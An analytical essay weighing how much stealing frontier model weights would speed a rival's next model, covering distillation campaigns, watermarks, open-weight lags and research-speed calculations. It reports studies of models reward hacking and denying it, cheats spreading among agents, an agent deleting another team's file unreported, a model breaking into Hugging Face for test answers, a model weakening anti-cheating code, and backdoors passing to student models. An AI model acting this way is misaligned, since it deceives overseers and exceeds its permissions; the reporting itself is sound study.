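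Having the weights could also make the problem worse, because a thief can record the teacher's probabilities for each token. Dubiński and colleagues found that several effects were stronger when the student learned from these probabilities instead of from the teacher's text, and one effect disappeared without them.

Even a grader's scores can carry a trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a small student model using scores from a judge that favoured one animal. The judge scored lists of numbers or invented words that the student had written. In 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, the student's preferences moved detectably towards the judge's animal. The shifts were tiny, changing the relative odds of two animals' names by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, so a thief with its own base model could probably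 use the stolen model as a grader without this problem.

Defences against hidden traits are at an early stage. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a way to find and block such a trait without knowing in advance what it is. The experiments used one small model, and the method relies on the trait showing up consistently across tasks, which a backdoor may not do.

### Models that cheat

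The fault most likely to slow a thief down is cheating, also called reward hacking, in which a model passes a check without doing the work. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that all five frontier models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

Models vary widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and two versions of Google's Gemini 4 cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large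 file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

A stolen model might be more honest than one a thief could download. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places on Gray Swan's test, while open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026). But these are released models, and the ones most worth stealing may not behave as well. For example, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

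Of the faults a stolen model might bring, cheating damages training data most directly. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on a set of cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time, so 37% of the passes involved cheating. A thief who used rejection sampling and kept every passing attempt would train the successor on a set in which more than a third of the examples demonstrated cheating.

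As with any unreliable check, the damage would be greatest on hard tasks, where honest solutions are rare.

Telling the models not to cheat helps, but it doesn't reliably stop them. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when given anti-cheating instructions.

### Cheating that spreads

A thief would probably run thousands of copies of the stolen model, and they would read and reuse one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when one agent in such a group cheats, using about 20,000 agents in 17 experiments. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The rules forbade writing code just to pass the test, but an agent could report the fault. Some agents could see their teammates' submissions.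 The figures below come from several of the experiments.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had read, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted before an audit reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |

The second row is the most worrying for anyone relying on a grader. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that saw the cheats still copied them. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat works partly as permission and partly as a demonstration of code that passes, and a rejected cheat still provides the demonstration.

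Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. Three rounds after the first wave of copying, 30% of agents were cheating in networks without warnings and 12% in networks with them.

The results depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the safest model to steal may change from one release to the next. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task involved a faulty test, so the experiments provide little evidence of how often an outbreak would start in a real laboratory.

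Something similar has happened in automated research. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on unsolved maths problems with a program that checked their proofs. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made an open conjecture trivially true without changing its text. The platform saved every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques. The agents soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour that also seems to have spread among agents, through a message board. It is unclear how much the board mattered, because the agents that found it were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

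If agents report that a new training method works because one of them tampered with the test, the thief may use the method in a large training run and discover the mistake only after weeks of computing. Cheating can also make the stolen model look much more useful for research than it is.

Some precautions are fairly easy. The thief can repair faulty tests, keep rejected work out of shared files and start new agents for new tasks. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. Among fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, not far above the 32% rate for agents that had seen no cheat. Developers face the same faults and still get a lot of work out of their models. Cheating would probably reduce the speed gain, through extra checks and wasted runs, but not come close to eliminating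 it.

### Accident or sabotage?

Sabotage would mean making a successor worse, or giving it a hidden aim, while the work appeared sound. This differs from cheating, where the model is trying to pass a test. There is plenty of evidence for accidental faults but much less for sabotage.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. An agent that hides a shortcut is deceiving its user, but it isn't necessarily trying to make the project fail. The closest case to sabotage comes from an experiment published in 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tests later worked on a codebase for AI safety research, where it tried to weaken the code for preventing such cheating in order to protect its own way of scoring well. There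 is no public evidence of a model sabotaging a successor because it objected to the people building it.

A developer might also deliberately train a backdoor into its model, or an attacker might do so without the developer knowing. Dubiński and colleagues' experiment with French answers shows that a backdoor can partly transfer to a student model with the same base model, even when neither the trigger nor the response appears in the student's training data.

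Sabotage would slow the thief only if it made the successor noticeably worse, and the thief would then have a good chance of catching it, because laboratories test their models constantly. A hidden loyalty that affected the successor's behavior only on rare occasions would be much harder to find. It wouldn't delay the successor at all, but the thief wouldn't know that the model it had built was loyal to someone else.

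### Would the model refuse to help?

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a 79-page document on how they should behave. Anthropic treats it as the final authority on the subject and uses it at several stages of training. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), the constitution puts Anthropic's instructions first, then those of the businesses that build on Claude, then those of users.

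Claude's constitution says that Claude doesn't owe someone obedience just because they have "gained control over Claude's weights or training process", in a passage quoted in *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution*. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, it is meant to stop helping, but not to sabotage the thief's work.

Training on documents about Claude's constitution could have some effect on how a stolen Claude model behaves. In Anthropic's experiments on older models, this training made Claude behave better in situations quite unlike those in the documents. A stolen model that recognised its situation might well refuse to help, and a thief using it on a large scale would have to deal with those refusals before getting much work done.

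But the model may never get strong evidence that it has been stolen. Its only information about its surroundings is the text it receives, and *Terrified Comments* points out that such text is easy to fake. A request to fix a bug in training code looks much the same in a thief's laboratory as in any other company. If Claude accepted weaker evidence, anyone who could slip a false claim of theft into its input could make it stop working for honest customers.

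The thief can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. This might take some time and make the model slightly less capable, but it would be a minor job for a laboratory that can build a frontier model.

Anthropic's constitution may not cover the models most worth stealing. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write it, said in a personal capacity that it applies to Anthropic's mainline production models and not necessarily to internal ones. Its provision on stolen models still seems worth having, since it has little downside for Anthropic and might catch a careless thief, but it would probably delay a competent one by only days or weeks.

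### Marks in the successor

Developers can watermark a model's text by having the software around the model slightly favour certain tokens, in a pattern that only the developer knows. Vo and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Sander and colleagues in which the pattern persisted in a student model trained on watermarked text. The pattern was too faint for the standard detector, but a purpose-built test could find it with provable confidence.

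A developer can detect a faint pattern by collecting a lot of text. Suppose a student picks favoured tokens 51% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In 1,000 tokens, it would pick about 510 instead of 500, a difference too small to distinguish from chance because random variation is typically around 16. In 100,000 tokens, it would pick about 51,000 instead of 50,000, while random variation would be only about 158. A gap of more than six times the typical variation is very unlikely to be luck, even allowing for dependence between neighbouring tokens.

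Watermarking works much better against distillation through paid accounts than against theft. The software that runs the model adds the watermark as the model writes, so the watermark isn't in the weights. A thief who runs the weights with different software gets text without the watermark.

Marks in the weights would be harder to avoid. Banerjee suggests using a secret passphrase to recognise a stolen model. This is a kind of backdoor, and some of it might survive in a successor built on the same weights. If the thief published the successor's weights, the developer could also search them for leftover traits, as Vo and colleagues did with student models that preferred owls. Neither method is likely to work on a successor pretrained from scratch, except perhaps where it copied the stolen model's visible habits of style.

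Identifying the teacher wouldn't prove theft either. A rival could have collected the same outputs through paid accounts or from the web, which now contains a lot of text from popular models. The evidence would be much stronger if the developer had never released the teacher model.

Detection would come too late to slow the first successor, because the developer can test it only once outsiders can use it. Exposure could still harm the thief afterwards if governments restricted the thief's access to chips or the developer tightened its own security. A thief worried about this could keep the successor in its own data centres and give up the income from selling it.

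## What could the rival do without the theft?

A laboratory that could make good use of a stolen frontier model already has a lot of AI help. Its engineers use AI models to write code, and they will train their next model partly on synthetic data with or without the theft. The speed gain is only the time the theft saves compared with this baseline, however much of the work the stolen model does.

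Without the theft, the rival can use its own models, open-weight models from other developers, and closed models that it rents, choosing the best for each job. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is currently the best open-weight model, so for Moonshot the first two are the same. An intelligence agency with plenty of chips but no AI laboratory has only open-weight and rented models. Some rivals also have private models that are better than anything they have published, so outsiders will tend to underestimate this baseline.

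### How far behind are open-weight models?

People usually measure the gap in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a broad index of benchmarks and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

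Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI averaged the gap from January to May 2026 on its own index of AI capabilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to compare the length of tasks that models can complete. Two estimates concern hacking ability: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI. A LessWrong forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, draws on 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

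| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Broad benchmark index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Broad benchmark index | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity tasks | 4–7 months |
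| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |

Open-weight models trail by less on public benchmarks than on private ones, but the public figures may understate the gap. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, and its scores then overstate how well it handles unfamiliar work. Research is mostly unfamiliar work, so private benchmarks are probably the better guide to how far an open-weight model trails as a research assistant.

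A lag in months also doesn't show how much worse a model is at a particular job. By Mozilla's estimate, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model available at the same time, but either is good enough for tasks that take a person less than eight hours. A lot of engineering work is that short. On PostTrainBench, the test of post-training skill, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored within about a point of Claude Opus 4.8 when both used the same software. A thief who wanted help with post-training would gain very little by stealing Opus 4.8.

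### Models that nobody can rent

All these estimates measure the lag from the day a closed model became public. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and open-weight models take another three months to match it, a thief who takes the weights on the first day of internal use gets them seven months before an open-weight equivalent is available. These estimates would count only three of those months.

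In spring 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected cyber defenders. About five months later, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, showed similar hacking abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). During those five months, a rival that wanted these abilities couldn't buy access to them as it could with an ordinary public model, so it had to build them, get them from one of the defenders, or steal them.

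Predictions of such gaps have not been very reliable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Those benchmarks did not specifically measure hacking, so K3 did not prove Amodei wrong. Barry's later estimate of 6 to 7 months is at the low end of Amodei's range.

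### How rivals rent models they are not allowed to use

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but resellers do. Anthropic describes networks of fraudulent accounts that spread requests across its own service and other companies' clouds, replace any account that Anthropic bans, and mix a laboratory's requests with those of unrelated customers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

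In February 2026 the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 such accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, or roughly 7,700 per exchange. The table applies the same rate to the other two, a crude assumption that still indicates the scale.

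| Laboratory | Exchanges | Tokens, very roughly | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1 billion | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 26 billion | Coding, agents, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 100 billion | Agentic coding and tool use |

DeepSeek's training set for R1 had about 4.3 billion tokens. The text MiniMax took from Claude could have filled it more than twenty times, while the text DeepSeek took would have filled about a quarter of it.

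Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and other metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during that campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Outsiders can't check the attribution because Anthropic described its evidence but didn't publish the records.

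OpenAI made a similar complaint that month. It told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to the online journal Just Security.

### The row over Kimi K3

On July 22, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of large-scale covert distillation of Claude Fable 5. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used to train K3, and that researchers disagreed about whether the timing made this possible.

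Moonshot's Randy Xian replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quoted researchers who called the accusation political and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

Xian's argument is strong against the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's outputs, but weaker against the claim that Fable helped. A laboratory can use a new teacher without redoing the pretraining, by adding the teacher's answers in the last weeks of post-training, and MiniMax had shown how quickly it could change teachers. The window may also have been longer than 15 days, because Raschka's figures imply that Fable 5 was publicly available by about June 9. Five weeks is still a short time to collect, filter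 and train on a large dataset.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also said Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, without saying how much or how they knew.

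The advisory is the most detailed public account, but some of its details are inconsistent. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. The first versions of V3 and R1 were out by January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions, or combined several campaigns into one account. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download.

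The agencies also criticized DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure for leaving out the cost of distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considered this the sharpest line in the document. The figure does understate what the model cost to develop, but DeepSeek had said from the start that it covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

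One allegation is about research rather than training data. The NSA, CISA and FBI say MiniMax used Claude Code for its internal software development. If so, a rival was already using a rented frontier model for some of the engineering that a stolen one would do.

On September 30, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to a brief report by Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) described reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. Those reports rest largely on anonymous sources and statements from American AI providers, and no public technical evidence confirms them. If they are true, companies blocked by one supplier mostly switch to another.

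In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) notes that a rival can buy other people's conversations with a frontier model, which is harder to stop than direct collection. Martindale also reports that China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

### Did distillation make the difference?

These campaigns are the closest thing to a natural experiment on what a rival gains from someone else's frontier model, but the experiment is a poor one. Nobody knows what Kimi K3 or MiniMax's models would have scored without Claude, and no comparable Chinese lab is known to have abstained from such campaigns.

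Those who think distillation mattered a great deal can point out that the companies allegedly ran thousands of disguised accounts. Doing so costs money and risks exposure, so somebody presumably thought the data were worth it. Direct experiments also support this view, including DeepSeek's own distillation of R1 into Qwen models. Epoch AI finds that such distilled models can match conventionally trained ones on GPQA, a science test, with several times less pretraining compute, and on the MATH test with more than a hundred times less.

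The difference between those two results suggests that savings on one test are a bad guide to savings overall. For broader evidence, Epoch AI cites Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of that model's pipeline, so it accounts for at most a factor of six. Epoch AI also compares GPT-5-mini with GPT-5. The smaller model plausibly has several times fewer parameters, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could cut the computing power a rival needs several-fold.

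If distillation made each chip three times as productive, that would help a lot. But Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so the two companies together would still be at a more than threefold disadvantage.

The laboratories' own work matters because distillation can't supply everything they need. To get a model that reasons well in many environments, a developer normally needs large-scale reinforcement learning, with its own tasks and software. Epoch AI also reports that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which would be strange if they were mainly copying. DeepSeek invented a training method, now common at other laboratories, that compares each answer with the average of its group. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with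 several times less computing power. Knowing that it was possible may have helped them as much as any data did.

DeepSeek is the hardest case for the American agencies. Its known traffic with Claude was small, if the rough token estimate is right. The agencies also list models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as sources, but give no volumes for them.

Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* takes a middle position. The venture capital firm credits Chinese laboratories with excellent researchers, substantial computing power and strong pretrained models, but argues that distillation shortens the expensive final stage of turning a strong base model into a near-frontier one. It thinks distillation explains a meaningful share of their advantage over American open-weight developers, who are the closest thing to a comparison group. Raschka's figures put that advantage at about three months,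 but they compare one Chinese model with one American one, and the models' developers differ in many other ways.

Sequoia's view fits the evidence best. Distillation probably helped all the accused companies to some degree and some of them a lot, particularly with coding and agents, where the volumes were largest. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development goes well beyond anything they have published.

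Today's lags already include whatever distillation contributes. If Chinese laboratories have been collecting outputs since late 2024, Kimi K3.1 Pro is three months behind even with that help. If American companies shut the resellers out, a rival could do less without a theft, and stealing the weights would become more attractive. Better defences against distillation therefore make it more important to secure the weights.

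### What possession adds to rented access

A thief with the weights gets several things that a customer does not. They are not equally useful for building a successor.

The most valuable thing a rival gains from the theft, by far, is access to models that the developer doesn't sell, which it can't get through fraudulent accounts. A stronger teacher model helps most on the hard problems that public models, rented or downloaded, still fail. If the unreleased model is much better at research than public ones, the rival has no substitute for it.

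Stealing the model would also free the rival from the developer's supervision, which matters more for research than for collecting answers. To get real help from a rented model, the rival's engineers have to send their training code, failed runs and plans to a competitor that is looking for them, through resellers they can't fully trust. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. The developer can also cut off access at any moment, which is a nuisance for a rival collecting data and much worse for one whose agents run its experiments around the clock.

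NSA, CISA and FBI also advise companies that suspect distillation to alter their models' answers slightly, so that they are less useful as training data. The agencies say the Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect this. A program can catch a spoiled maths answer fairly easily, but a slightly worse essay or a subtly biased grade would be much harder to notice. A thief running the weights avoids this problem because the developer can't alter the answers.

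Third, a thief can generate as much text as its chips allow. That adds little for plain training data, because MiniMax's campaign apparently yielded far more than a set like R1's needs. Volume matters more for grading. Scoring 16 answers to each of 100,000 prompts takes 1.6 million requests, nearly half as many as in Moonshot's entire Claude campaign. Analysing each answer 64 times takes about 102 million, more than six times the traffic of all three campaigns together. But open-weight models can do much of the routine grading almost as well, so a thief would need this volume from the stolen model mainly for work that weaker graders get wrong.

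The last item is the full text of the model's reasoning, which does make better training data. The accused companies clearly wanted it. DeepSeek had Claude imagine and write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning in a later phase of its campaign. Such reconstructions may leave out the false starts and corrections that a student model could learn from. But open-weight reasoning models show all their reasoning for free, and student models have learned a great deal from them.

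A thief can also retrain the weights, for example to make a better grader, or use them as the starting point for a successor. The benefit depends on how far the stolen model is ahead of the thief's own. Moonshot would gain little by starting from a model only slightly better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, especially if it had to rebuild its software around an unfamiliar architecture.

Renting has one advantage over stealing. A customer gets the next model on the day it comes out, as MiniMax did, while a stolen copy stays as it was when it was taken. A rival that steals a model can still rent newer ones.

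### When the theft is worth most

Suppose a large Chinese laboratory had stolen Claude Fable 5.1 on the day of its release in early September. It could have rented the same model through resellers that week, and by early November anyone could download a model with the same benchmark score. The theft would have given the laboratory some privacy, some reliability and a lot of cheap grading for two months. Its own next model would probably have come only slightly sooner.

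The same laboratory would gain much more from stealing a model that the developer keeps to itself, provided the model is clearly better at research than anything on sale. The laboratory's advantage would last until the developer released that model or something as good, or until other laboratories caught up. If the developer released it after a month, the laboratory would hardly have had time to connect the model to its own clusters, but if the developer kept it internal for a year, the laboratory might have most of that year to use it.

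A theft would also help a rival more if it would otherwise have only weaker models to work with. A secret government project may have thousands of chips but be unwilling to send any questions to an American company. It could still use open-weight models, which are eight to ten months behind on the private benchmarks. Stealing even a model that had already been released would help such a project considerably, if it had the researchers to use it.

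## How much faster would the next model arrive?

Two calculations turn the evidence on AI-assisted work into an estimate of how many months sooner the next model would arrive. The first uses how much code people produce to estimate how much research they get done. The second uses the amount of research labour to estimate the pace of AI progress, which also depends on chips. Several of the inputs are little better than guesses, so it matters how much the estimate changes when they are varied.

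### From code to research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, attempted the first calculation in July 2026, starting from the eightfold rise in code per person at Anthropic. Kwa treats research output as the product of code and everything else a researcher does, such as reading, thinking and planning experiments:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of the values people call reasonable. If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

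The earlier range of 1.8 to 4.5 was for researchers who code 8 times as fast. If they instead produce 8 times as much code, the range is much narrower, because the amount of code also reflects how they choose to spend their time.

| How easily code replaces other work | Coding speed-up that would explain 8 times the code | Share of time then spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
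| Moderately (the formula above) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Very easily | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will spend less of their time coding. An eightfold rise in code would then require coding to have become enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, researchers will code nearly all day, and a modest coding speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold rise. The two effects almost cancel at eightfold, which Kwa calls a mathematical coincidence, but they would cancel less neatly at fiftyfold.

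A bigger worry is that each line of code may accomplish less than it used to. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per finished task when they could use AI. Kwa uses a middle value of 1.83, which reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold. If we also account for AI speeding up important code less than trivial code, research output comes to between 1.84 and 2.08 times its old level.

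AI also makes it easy to write code that hardly matters. People at METR have built a web page for watching long agent runs and redone a project's entire statistical analysis as a sanity check. Some researchers may be coding more just because it has become more fun.

On the other hand, the figure of 2.83 applies if AI does not help with the other half of the job. If AI makes that half even 1.3 times as productive, the figure rises to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the analysis.

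### From research to progress

The second calculation needs a rule for combining people and chips. Ryan Greenblatt proposed one in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from a nonprofit that works on AI safety:

research pace = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Labour and the computing power the laboratory uses for experiments are both measured as multiples of their normal levels. Doubling both doubles the pace. If labour rises to 2.83 and computing power stays at 1, the pace rises to 2.83^0.55, or 1.77 times its normal level.

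A labour speed-up of 2.83 means that AI helps as much as if everyone did everything 2.83 times as fast, including thinking and sitting in meetings. Greenblatt thinks having 2.83 times as many people would help much less. So the number of copies of a stolen model that a thief can run is a poor guide to the labour speed-up.

The formula covers only progress from better methods, usually called algorithmic progress. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better methods and the other third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't provide. If research goes 1.77 times as fast, overall progress is therefore 2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3, or about 1.5, times as fast. The same calculation gives 2.7 for AI Lab Watch's example of employees who are ten times faster, close to its rough estimate of three.

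Estimates of the labour speed-up needed to double overall progress vary widely. Greenblatt's numbers imply about 5.3, and Greenblatt reports that the model behind the AI 2027 team's forecasts requires about 8. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. Its staff had reported a fourfold gain in a survey, so this would mean a speed-up of about 40. Greenblatt finds that very hard to believe, unless the survey measured something much looser than labour speed-up.

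Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives labour and experiments equal weight, so labour must speed up by the square of the research speed-up. To double overall progress, research must go two to three times as fast, which requires labour to go four to nine times as fast. Cotra adds that the required labour speed-up grows over time, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and estimates that it will be perhaps tenfold for Anthropic by autumn 2026.

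### The thief's twelve months

Suppose a thief would need twelve months to build its next model with its existing tools, which give it a labour speed-up of 1.5. Suppose also that the stolen model would give it a speed-up of 2.83, the figure Kwa's formula gives for Anthropic. All three numbers are assumptions.

Compared with working without AI, the existing tools make the thief's research 1.25 times as fast (1.5^0.55), and the stolen model makes it 1.77 times as fast. The theft multiplies the pace by 1.42 (1.77/1.25), so twelve months of work take about 8.5 months.

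The thief also needs chips to run the stolen model. If running it takes 30% of the thief's computing power, 70% is left for experiments, and the pace is 1.77 × 0.7^0.45, or 1.51. The twelve months then become about 9.9.

That comparison slightly understates the benefit of the theft, because the thief's existing tools need computing power too. If the thief already uses 10% of its chips to run open-weight models, twelve months of work would take about 9.5 months. If it already uses 30%, the stolen model needs no extra computing power, and the time is again 8.5 months. A rival that rents its models runs them on someone else's chips, so switching to a stolen copy could leave it able to run fewer experiments than before.

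Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers labour weights of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible. The table shows how long the twelve months take with each weight, assuming the existing tools use no chips.

| Weight on labour | Stolen model needs no chips | Stolen model needs 30% of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7.7 months | 8.6 months |
| 0.55 | 8.5 months | 9.9 months |
| 0.3 | 9.9 months | 12.7 months |

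In the bottom right corner, the theft slows the thief down. Using a stolen model as heavily as possible is therefore not always the best plan, and a sensible thief would notice the slowdown and run fewer copies. With Greenblatt's preferred weights, the theft stops being worthwhile once the stolen model takes more than about 54% of the chips. In other words, the stolen model speeds up research about as much as having 2.2 times the chips for experiments.

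The baseline matters at least as much as the exponents. According to Kwa, Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, before it reached 8. By the same square-root rule, research output was 1.6 and then 2.4 times its old level in those two quarters. A baseline of 1.5 therefore fits a rival whose tools are a little over half a year behind the stolen model. If its tools are only three months behind, the baseline is 2.4 and twelve months of work takes 11, so the rival saves one month instead of three and a half.

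Open-weight models trail frontier models by three months on one broad index and by eight to ten months on private benchmarks. Either figure could be the right baseline for a stolen model that is already on sale. An unreleased model would be further ahead of open-weight models.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic for the thief, because they treat all of the work as research. If a third of the thief's progress comes from larger training runs, as Redwood Research's post assumes, 8.5 months becomes 9.2. And if the final training run needs three months on the thief's chips, better research help won't shorten it unless the researchers find a more efficient way to do it.

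### Chips for the stolen model

A thief with few chips has to use a larger share of them to run the model. If running it for 1,000 researchers takes 10,000 chips, a developer with 500,000 chips would use 2% of them, which would slow its experiments very little. A thief with 35,000 chips would use 29%, which would cut its research pace by about 14%.

The 7% ratio between these two made-up totals comes from a real comparison. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This estimate compares two sites, so the gap between two particular laboratories could be much smaller or larger.

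With 7% of a developer's experimental computing power and equally productive researchers, a laboratory would do research at 0.07^0.45, or 30%, of the developer's pace. Using the stolen model would multiply that pace by 1.42, bringing it to 43% of the developer's, which is a large gain but still less than half. The laboratory might keep up for a while, because copying published methods takes less research than inventing them.

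*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that rising running costs may also make stolen weights less valuable. It considers what would happen if developers stopped training larger models and improved results by having models think for longer. Stealing the weights saves a thief the cost of training. If training costs stay flat while running costs rise a hundredfold, that saving doesn't grow. A thief who wants to use the model as widely as its developer does must still pay the running costs, which are by far the larger expense.

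Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times as much inference per task helps about as much as five times (10^0.7) as much pretraining. By the same rule, a thief who can run only a tenth as much inference per task as the developer would get results like those of a model pretrained with a fifth of the computing power. The loss would be greatest on long problems with checkable answers, where extra inference helps most and where training data from a frontier teacher model would be most valuable.

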